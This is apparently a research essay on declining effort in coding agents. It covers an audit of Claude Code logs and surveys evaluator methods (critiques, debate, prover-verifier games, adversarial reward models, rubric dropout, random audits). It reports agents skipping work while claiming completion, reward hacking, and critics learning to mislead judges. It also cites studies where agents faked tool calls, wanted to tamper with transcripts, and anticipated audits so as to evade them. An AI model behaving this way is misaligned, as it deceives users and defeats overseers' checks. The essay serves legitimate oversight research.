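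The logs cover 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. The main finding is that the agent read much less code before changing it.

| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

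Reading a file before editing it is a good example of substantive effort, and the logs record it directly. The measure is imperfect because a model that can hold more text in context may have less need to reread a file. But the rise in interruptions suggests that the edits were also getting worse.

The baseline is short and unstable. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the second, before most of the events that either side blames. The developer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to more than five across ten projects in March. One commenter on the complaint suggested that dozens of agents had added code so quickly that the program had become too tangled for any agent to work on properly.

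The most widely repeated number, 173, is weaker evidence than these. The developer wrote a script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue. The script was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. The developer added each phrase after an incident, so the list fits the period it came from. The categories in the report also add up to only 149, including 73 attempts to disown a problem, 40 requests for permission to continue, and 18 suggestions to stop.

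benvanik blames a cut in the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. Claude Code stopped displaying that text in early March, so the report estimates its length from a code attached to each block. By this estimate the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. It was about 560 at the start of March and 600 after 12 March. Less reasoning could therefore help explain the decline in February, but it does not explain why interruptions tripled in March, when the estimate barely moved.

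### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes and states that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had earlier described another change in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint. The table shows all four changes alongside the dates of the audit.

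| Start, 2026 | Change | Overlap with the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 arrives, and by default decides for itself how long to reason | Nearly all of it |
| 4 March | Default effort setting falls from high to medium, until 7 April | The last four weeks |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning in some sessions, until 10 April | The last week |
| 16 April | Instructions limit the length of the agent's messages, until 20 April | None |

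Nolan's summary lists the push for concision as one cause of the laziness reported in the audit, but the audit's data ended two weeks before that change. The lower effort setting also came too late to explain most of the decline, since reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Only the first change came at roughly the right time, but it coincided with a new model, so the logs can't be used to separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

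The audit's author also replied on Hacker News that the decline continued with effort set to maximum and the model's control over its own reasoning switched off. If that is right, neither default explains the decline in these sessions. The author believes Anthropic reduced reasoning when its computers were busy. The audit's figures give little support to this, because after 8 March the estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them.

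Anthropic lowered the effort setting partly to save resources. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to use fewer tokens, and Anthropic cites long delays and users' usage limits. The company denied that a shortage of computing power caused the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), and told Fortune that computing power is scarce across the industry. InfoQ (2026) also reports a complaint, absent from Anthropic's account, that Claude Code hands some of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model.

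The limit on message length is still useful evidence, because Anthropic tested it without changing the model. The instruction allowed 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests before release found no harm, but a broader set later included one on which the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The first tests had therefore failed to distinguish the better version of the product from the worse one. The result also shows that pressure to be brief can reduce the quality of work as well as the length of the report, though 3% is far too small to account for an agent that skips most of its files.

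Cherny, posting as bcherny, made another comparison after reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user whose effort setting was high throughout. He wrote that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The model and the setting were the same, so the model apparently failed to reason in turns that needed it. However, the sample is small, the transcripts were chosen because something went wrong, and the turns may have differed in difficulty.

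### Five possible causes compared

Each explanation of the reports makes different predictions about which work should go missing and what should bring it back.

| Cause | Where work should go missing | What should bring it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak evaluators in training | In parts that are hard to check, often with a claim of completion | A reliable check on those parts |
| A penalty on length or computing in training | Wherever extra work adds little to the expected score | Retraining with a lower penalty |
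| Limited room for text | Late in long sessions | More room, or smaller tasks |
| Product settings | In one product, from the date of a change | Reversing the change |
| Lack of ability | In the most difficult parts, whether or not they are easy to check | A more capable model |

Product settings probably contributed to the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. One user on Hacker News reported that forcing the model to reason more restored its earlier performance, but it also used tokens 40% faster. The three changes that Anthropic blames affected only Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, so they cannot explain what Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5. Another user noticed the same decline in Opus 4.6 while using another company's product.

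The size of the context window affects when agents stop. Opus 4.5, which had a 200,000-token window, often finished just before it ran out. Opus 4.6 had a million-token window, and its problems began later, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Running out of room can't be the only cause, since Opus 4.6 still had much of its window left. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents skipped some files even though all of them fitted in the window.

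Several Hacker News users who had seen no decline said they divide work into small steps and plan or review each one. Their experience fits almost every row of the table, because small steps take less room and are easier to do and check.

Lack of ability must explain some of what Greenblatt describes, particularly on conceptual work, but it is a weak explanation for files the agent never opened or gaps it can identify as soon as someone asks.

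The other two causes are harder to separate. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using much computing power, and that this can conflict with users' instructions. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, said that human raters preferred longer answers because they looked thorough, and that developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers are expensive. In his view, pushing too hard for concision makes models quietly do less than the user asked. Neither gave measurements, and outsiders cannot see what penalties the companies use.

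The reports describe omissions concentrated in the parts that are harder to check, together with write-ups that hide them. Of the five causes, only weak evaluation predicts both. A penalty for continuing to work alone gives a model no reason to claim that it finished. Unless the penalty is very high, it also should not make the model skip work whose absence a reliable evaluator would notice. Some such penalty probably matters as well, since the agents stopped sooner when Greenblatt mentioned time or a budget. If the evaluator could barely tell whether the model had done the less checkable parts, even a small penalty would be enough to favour skipping them, by the threshold derived earlier.

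## Making evaluators better at telling good work from bad

A developer can raise an evaluator's J by helping it judge each output or by improving the evaluator. More preference data and judges that reason before scoring brought some gains in the earlier experiments. Researchers have also tried critics, debates, solutions that are easier to check, adversarial examples, appeals and rubrics that change during training. The tests below measured correct answers, accurate verdicts or rubric scores, so none of them shows that any of these methods raises substantive effort.

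### Critiques that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads an output and writes down what is wrong with it. Checking one alleged flaw usually takes much less time than searching the whole output for flaws. If an agent claims to have reviewed 80 files and the critic names one that the agent never opened, the rater can check the log for that file.

Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques in 2022, and OpenAI's CriticGPT followed in 2024. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), this work showed that critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code written by models, although critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics, but their outputs are harder to criticise.

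*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a model checked facts more accurately than human raters when it was confident, and less accurately when it was not. A developer could therefore divide the checking, sending people only the cases where the model is unsure. The researchers gave raters eight different selections of the model's output on 611 such cases to see which kinds of help worked. This division relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which may stop being true once a policy learns what makes the model confident.

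The strongest recent evidence for critiques comes from model judges. Elasky and colleagues had a model write solutions to programming problems or to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from coloured grids. The same model then wrote a critique that agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received the author's defence of its solution and no critique.

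| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 points |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. A simpler prompt halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points.

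Where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and its true positive rate stayed about the same, so J rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. By the earlier formula, care that raises the chance of a good output from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn 0.03 to 0.04 more than before. This gain is modest, and some of it may come from comparing the critic with a one-sided defence, which makes judges more likely to agree with the author whether or not the author is right.

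Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less work. Critique helped only when the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer can test for both conditions on a small sample. But five pairings of critic and judge are too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved were also the most capable.

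### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. They hoped each debater would expose flaws that the judge would not have found alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate helps people correct their judgments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

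After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (J rose from −0.17 to 0.15). These participants started below chance, so even random second answers would have brought them to about 50%, and only the further 7.6 points are clear evidence that the debate helped. Participants who heard a single model argue for one answer did not improve, but they had started at 51%.

Combining participants' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related statements, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

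Model judges improved less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. Panels of model judges did not improve significantly either, which fits Kohli's finding that models share many of their errors.

All of these debates were fixed texts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate during training, where a policy can adapt to the judge. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge:

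1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique of it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.
5. Training updates the policy in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

With a critic, the policy reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak for many more steps than in training without a critic, where it fell while the reward kept rising.

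Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the notation of the earlier GRPO equations, where p is the share of bad outputs and σ is the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail scores,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{J}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs. The square root changes slowly unless nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so a stable MCC means that the scores kept pushing the policy towards correct answers. MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable much longer with one. Tests on fixed outputs cannot show whether MCC stays stable during training. The critic is the policy itself, so it can improve along with the author, which is probably why MCC stayed stable for longer.

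The method slows training. Only half of each batch trained the author, and the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable. Critics also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every prompt. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may have cut useful explanations. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

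Even a debate that works perfectly rewards only what the judge is asked to decide. Here the judge decided only on the final answer, so a lucky guess could receive as much reward as a careful solution. To reward thoroughness, developers would have to ask the judge whether the work was complete and give the critic a record of what the agent did.

### Training a model to write work that is easy to check

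Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used a prover-verifier game to train a model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover sometimes has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the verifier learns from these attempts.

The aim is to train a verifier that passes every correct solution the prover writes (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution anyone could write (soundness). Such a verifier would have a J of 1, and no policy could learn to fool it through further training, but real training only approaches this ideal.

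*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that solutions also became easier to check for people with limited time. But the prover solved only 60% of grade-school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of it by separating solving from explaining:

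1. Train a solver only to get correct answers, then leave it unchanged.
2. Train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that the verifier finds them convincing, without changing the answers.
3. Train the same translator, in a "sneaky" role, to write convincing arguments for wrong answers.
4. Train the verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones in both sets of texts.
5. Repeat, and include the sneaky arguments from earlier rounds in the verifier's training.

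On grade-school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single prover, trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs, reached only 22.3%. This gap exaggerates the advantage of translation, because the original method lost far less accuracy in its own test. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may also have scored lower because it could not reason before writing its proof.

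The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing arguments in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Separating the solver from the translator can make low effort harder to detect. A translation counts as faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, even if the reasoning is different, so if the solver skipped a step, the translator could write a plausible version of it. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which are rarely available for hard-to-check tasks.

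### Attacking a reward model to find its mistakes

A reward model's worst mistakes often concern outputs unlike any in its training data, so a developer can look for them deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM:

1. Take the reward model to be repaired (R₁) and a second reward model (R₂).
2. Train an attacking policy to write outputs that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores poorly.
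3. Keep the outputs that R₁ scores above the average ordinary output and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary output, labelled as the better of the two, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data.
5. Train a new reward model from scratch, then attack and retrain once more.

The attacking policy's reward for an output is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

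T is the average R₁ score of ordinary outputs for the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1, so the attacker gains most from outputs with very low R₂ scores. C is large enough that an output without a high R₁ score always earns less than one with a high score.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the attacking output was worse in 79% to 100% of sampled pairs. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

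Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against repaired reward models. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best quality was only slightly higher. On RewardBench, the reward model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, which corresponds to J rising from 0.67 to 0.68. A fixed test set contains few of the strange outputs that a policy finds during long training, so it can miss most of the benefit of such repairs.

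The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

Adv-RM finds only mistakes that the two reward models do not share. If both models give high scores to confident claims of completion, they will not disagree about a half-finished job with a confident report, and the attack will probably miss it. Adv-RM is therefore better suited to removing obvious nonsense than low-effort work that is made to look good.

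*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler attack. At each step, the reward model scores several outputs to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring output relative to reference outputs. The objective also requires the model to keep predicting the human preferences in its data. When the retrained model chose among a policy's summaries, its choices beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. But if showy outputs impressed the human raters, requiring the model to predict their preferences would preserve that mistake.

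### Appeals against wrongful rejections

Cai and colleagues add a second stage that estimates how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, and adjust the training accordingly:

1. The checker passes or rejects every answer.
2. A small model judge rechecks a random share of the rejected answers.
3. The number of reversals, scaled up to all rejections, gives an estimate of how many correct answers the checker missed.
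4. Dividing that estimate by itself plus the number of passed answers gives the estimated false negative rate, r.
5. Training gives each passed answer a weight of r and each rejected answer a weight of r − 1, in place of the usual advantages.

They compared this correction with simply giving credit for answers whose appeals succeeded. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

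| Policy | Checker alone | Model judge alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone made three of the four policies worse. In the MATH-500 counts given earlier, the model judge passed 70% of wrong answers, which may explain why. If that judge reviewed every answer the checker rejected, J could be no higher than 0.30 even if it accepted every correct one, compared with 0.80 for the checker alone. An appeal therefore helps only if the second evaluator rejects most of the bad outputs it reviews.

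The correction did better than the checker alone for all four policies, by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but it does not raise J because its weights add no information about which answers are good. The weights, r and r − 1, are the ordinary scores of 1 and 0 with 1 − r subtracted from both.

The correction changes how training uses the scores. If every answer in a group fails, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but the corrected weights push the policy away from all of those answers. Some or all of the gain may come from such differences. This would also explain why the results barely changed when the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong false negative rate.

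Their other correction, which needs both error rates, is more relevant to effort. It replaces each pass-or-fail score with

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

On average, good outputs then score 1 and bad outputs score 0, however weak the evaluator is. The weak evaluator in the earlier example had a false positive rate of 0.65 and a J of 0.15, and hasty work outscored careful work by 0.025. If developers apply the correction before subtracting the penalty for care, careful work scores 0.70 (its 80% success rate minus the penalty of 0.1) and hasty work scores 0.30.

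This method adds noise. A pass now scores about 2.3 and a fail about −4.3, so training would need many more outputs to detect the difference between good and bad work. The error rates must also be correct and stay correct, and they won't if the policy learns to present bad outputs in a way that gets more of them past the evaluator. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy, not effort, so the benefit for careful work is only a prediction.

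Both corrections raised average accuracy in a test with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. Accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections.

### Changing the rubric during training

A policy that trains on the same rubric for long enough can learn phrases and layouts that satisfy generic criteria such as "well organised". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by leaving out some criteria at random:

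1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The judge grades each response on every criterion in the rubric.
3. The training program drops a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and always keeps at least three.
4. It scores all 16 responses on the criteria that remain, so that their scores are comparable.
5. It makes a new random selection at the next step.

Dropping criteria at random needs no extra calls to the judge. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout leaves their relative sizes unchanged on average and affects only how much they vary. Suppose one response leads its group by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.2 on each of five. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both responses have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Responses that are better in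 many ways therefore get a steadier signal. The researchers offer this as intuition for why dropout might work and do not claim to have established it.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator. Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on a medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science one. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. With dropout, the gold score on the science benchmark still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

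The paper's counts at step 600 make it possible to calculate the training judge's J, treating the gold evaluator's verdicts as the truth:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Criteria met | Criteria wrongly credited | Judge's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | None | 48.7% | 41.5% | 0.14 |
| Medicine | Half | 52.3% | 37.9% | 0.15 |
| Science | None | 46.0% | 43.4% | 0.19 |
| Science | Half | 53.4% | 34.7% | 0.25 |

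The judge remained poor at telling whether a criterion had been met. Dropout does more to slow the policy's exploitation of a weak judge than to improve the judge's ability to tell good work from bad.

Nearly every result comes from a single run, so random variation between runs is a serious concern. The 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with half the criteria dropped. They scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one showed a clear gain. The larger improvement in science is harder to attribute to chance.

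Too much dropout also does harm. At 60% dropout, the medical score was slightly lower than with none. An alternative to dropout, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most, did even worse.

Dropping criteria at random may remove one but keep another that covers much the same thing, so block dropout removes similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, but the 2.8-point difference falls to about 0.9 when averaged over both pairs of runs.

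The rubric dropout results come closest to showing a rise in substantive effort. Late in training without dropout, responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model met 55.9% of the science criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of those that asked for limitations, up from 52.4%. In medicine, it met 44.0% of the criteria on taking context into account, up from 31.3%, while its results on the communication criteria hardly changed.

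These gains are in content that usually takes more work to produce, but a response can list a study's limitations without careful thought about the study. The gold evaluator was also a model grading against a rubric, so qualities that the rubric left out did not affect its scores either.

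## Audits and rewards for honest reporting

A developer with a good but expensive evaluator can use it to audit a random share of the outputs and let a cheap evaluator score the rest.

In the earlier example of careful and hasty work, care paid only if J was above 0.2. The weak evaluator had a J of 0.15 and the strong one a J of 0.70. If the strong evaluator scores a random share p of the outputs, the average J is

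$$(1-p) \times 0.15 + p \times 0.70$$

This exceeds 0.2 once p is above about 9%. If an output that fails an audit also loses 5 points, compared with the 1 point a pass earns, auditing 1.3% of outputs is enough. So careful work can be worth the effort even though a weak evaluator scores nearly all outputs.

### Heavy fines or frequent checks

The example suggests that a heavy fine could replace frequent audits. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. In the simplest version of his model, deterrence depends only on the chance multiplied by the severity, so an authority can save money by checking less often and punishing more heavily.

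*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that when a client can inspect work at random, there may be no best contract, because the client can always inspect a little less often and raise the payments to match. The nearly optimal contracts combine enormous payments with near-zero probabilities, and the paper calls them impractical.

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction in the experiments they used to measure rent (the part of a reward model's score that the gold evaluator does not back). They trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model and audited each output with probability p. An output that escaped the audit kept the reward model's score, z_p. An audited output instead received

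$$R = z_g - F \times \max(0, \rho - \tau)$$

where z_g is the gold score, ρ is the rent and F is the size of the fine. The tolerance τ was the level of rent that 90% of the starting policy's outputs stayed below, so ordinary errors by the reward model cost nothing extra.

The researchers held p × F at 1 and varied p. Because the audits used the gold evaluator during training, the researchers measured the results with two judge models from another model family. The judges compared the trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting policy's answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained policy's answer.

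| Training condition | Outputs audited | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Rare audits, heavy fine | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, light fine | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Gold evaluator scores everything | 100% | – | 0.757 | −0.26 |

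The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate p, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Rare audits with heavy fines barely beat no audits. Most of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, but the three runs at 5% varied a good deal, so it is unclear where the benefit levels off.

Auditing 5% of outputs achieved nearly half of the gain from having the gold evaluator score every output, which is encouraging when the best evaluator is a slow human expert.

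The rare heavy fines halved the capture index, the share of the score gain that does not reflect better quality, but they did not make the answers noticeably better.

### Why the heavy fine worked badly

Becker's model of crime assumes that offenders know the penalty and their odds of being caught, but a policy in training learns only from the outputs it samples. A penalty that is rarely applied therefore gives a very noisy training signal.

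Suppose an output has rent e above the tolerance. When p × F is 1, its average fine is e at any audit rate, but the standard deviation of the fine is

$$e \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

That is 2e when p is 20% and 7e when p is 2%. The policy wrote eight outputs per prompt, and with 2% audits about 85% of these groups contained no audited output, so training rewarded rent as usual. In the other groups, a single audited output could dominate the update. Wang and colleagues report that the most extreme negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none, and they attribute part of the result to this.

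Their training method did not divide by each group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so a heavy penalty would lose most of its effect under it. If one output in a group of eight is penalized and the other seven have equal scores, the penalized output's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 5 or 50. Developers who use GRPO can therefore hardly make up for rare audits by raising the penalty.

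The experiment also tilts slightly towards frequent audits. An extra unit of rent above the tolerance raises the reward by 1 if the output escapes the audit and lowers it by F if it does not, so the average change is

$$(1-p) - pF = -p$$

The policy thus lost 0.2 per extra unit of rent with frequent audits and only 0.02 with rare ones. Holding p × F fixed did not keep the incentive quite constant, because an audit takes away the undeserved reward as well as imposing the fine. This effect seems small at a 5% audit rate, where audits without a fine added only 1.4 points to the win rate. The researchers did not test audits without a fine at 20%.

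### Targeted audits and cheaper substitutes

Random audits mostly check outputs with nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious outputs, meaning those that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama reward model did. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the starting policy's outputs.

Auditing outputs on which two reward models disagreed gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 0.731, and a capture index of 0.05. But the models disagreed more as the policy changed, so the share of outputs audited grew to 8.2%. The gain per thousand audits was about the same as with random audits of 5% of outputs.

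The paper concludes that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, but this depends on the comparison. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many gold evaluations as targeted audits and still had a lower win rate. Targeting looks better once the budget exceeds a few per cent. However, the gold evaluator scored the targeted policy no higher than the policy trained without audits, so only the judges rated it as an improvement.

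Two remedies that need no gold evaluator made the answers worse. A length penalty reduced the win rate to 0.604, from 0.666 in training with no audits. Giving each output the lower of two reward models' scores reduced it to 0.614, and the average answer grew to 728 tokens.

The length penalty is a small example of penalizing effort. It shows that a penalty can seem harmless early in training and still shorten answers later. In trial runs of 150 steps, the researchers chose a penalty that left the average length almost unchanged, at 230 tokens against 240 for the starting policy. By step 600 the average had fallen to 152 tokens. The capture index had also risen to 0.60, so the shorter answers were not more honest.

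### What the policy can see and alter

Tax economists look for evasion by counting how many people report incomes just below a threshold that would bring closer inspection. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to targeted audits. They drew on a 2026 theory by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden about when random oversight deters AI agents that can conceal what they do. The theory predicts that an agent can stop just short of triggering an audit if it can anticipate the rule that triggers one.

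The excess of outputs just below the audit threshold was 3.7% under targeted audits and 0.1% under random ones, which have no threshold to avoid. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is at most a hint of evasion. The share of outputs that triggered an audit rose during training, which rules out large-scale evasion.

Random selection removes the threshold but requires that the agent not learn the result of the draw in advance. This is easy in training, since the developer can draw after the output is finished. It is harder when an agent works step by step inside a computer system. *Blindfold* (2026) measured real agent systems and found that, before the agent committed to an action, they leaked whether an audit was coming. An agent that knew what to look for could make an audit-based guarantee fail. The problem was fixed either by hiding the traces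 or by making a fresh draw for every action instead of one for the whole task.

Auditors also need records that the agent cannot rewrite. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of coding agents that cheat on tests, compares its results with those of an investigation into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents under evaluation carried out the attack. At least 20% of them showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. In the 80-file job, auditors could not rely on the log of opened files if the agent could write it.

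### Auditors who stop looking

In the schemes described so far, the developer fixes the audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which the auditor is also a model in training, with its own rewards. A solver model produces an answer, and the auditor decides whether to audit it.

The solver gains an extra Ω from a bad answer, for example because a persuasive wrong answer pleases raters. It receives r_A if its answer is good or nobody audits it, and the lower reward r_M if an audit exposes it. The solver therefore does better with good answers only if

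$$p_{\text{audit}} \times (r_A - r_M) > \Omega$$

This is Becker's rule again. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a bad answer, loses r_fp for wrongly accusing a good one, and pays r_audit for every audit. If most answers are good, auditing loses money. The two sides balance when

$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}} \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

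At the balance point, the share of good answers does not depend on the solver's penalty. Suppose Ω is 1, and the auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for each audit, and loses nothing further for a false accusation. With a penalty of 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers, and 90% of answers are good. With a penalty of 50, the auditor checks only 2%, and the share of good answers is still 90%. The heavier penalty only reduces auditing. To get better answers at the balance point, the developer has to reduce the auditor's loss per audit or increase the reward for catches.

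Agarwal and colleagues point out that this balance is unstable, so two learning models may not settle into it. They propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver honest while audits stay rare. A developer who commits to auditing a fixed share of outputs at random avoids the problem, as long as nobody cuts the audit budget when results start to look good.

Audits and rewards for honest reporting need some process that eventually reveals whether an answer was good. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a plain-language post about the same research, says that without such a process, developers are asking for good behaviour where they cannot check it and must rely on how training generalises. Audits help when checking work takes a lot of resources, but not when even the best available evaluator has a J near 0.

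### Credit for admitting failure

If a wrong answer and an admission of failure both score 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is why training on accuracy alone encourages guessing. The usual correction is to score a confident wrong answer below an admission of failure.

Let a correct answer earn 1, an admission earn a, and a wrong answer lose w. If q is the chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score when

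$$q > \frac{a + w}{1 + w}$$

With a = 0.1 and w = 1, the model should answer if it has more than a 55% chance of being right. With w = 3, the threshold is 77.5%.

Such a rule also changes the reward for careful work, which now avoids a loss as well as earning a pass. The table applies the rule to the weak evaluator from the earlier example, where J is 0.15 and the effort of careful work subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

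| Loss for failing the check | Careful work | Hasty work | Admitting failure | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.695 | 0.10 | Hasty work |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.10 | Careful work |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | Admitting failure |

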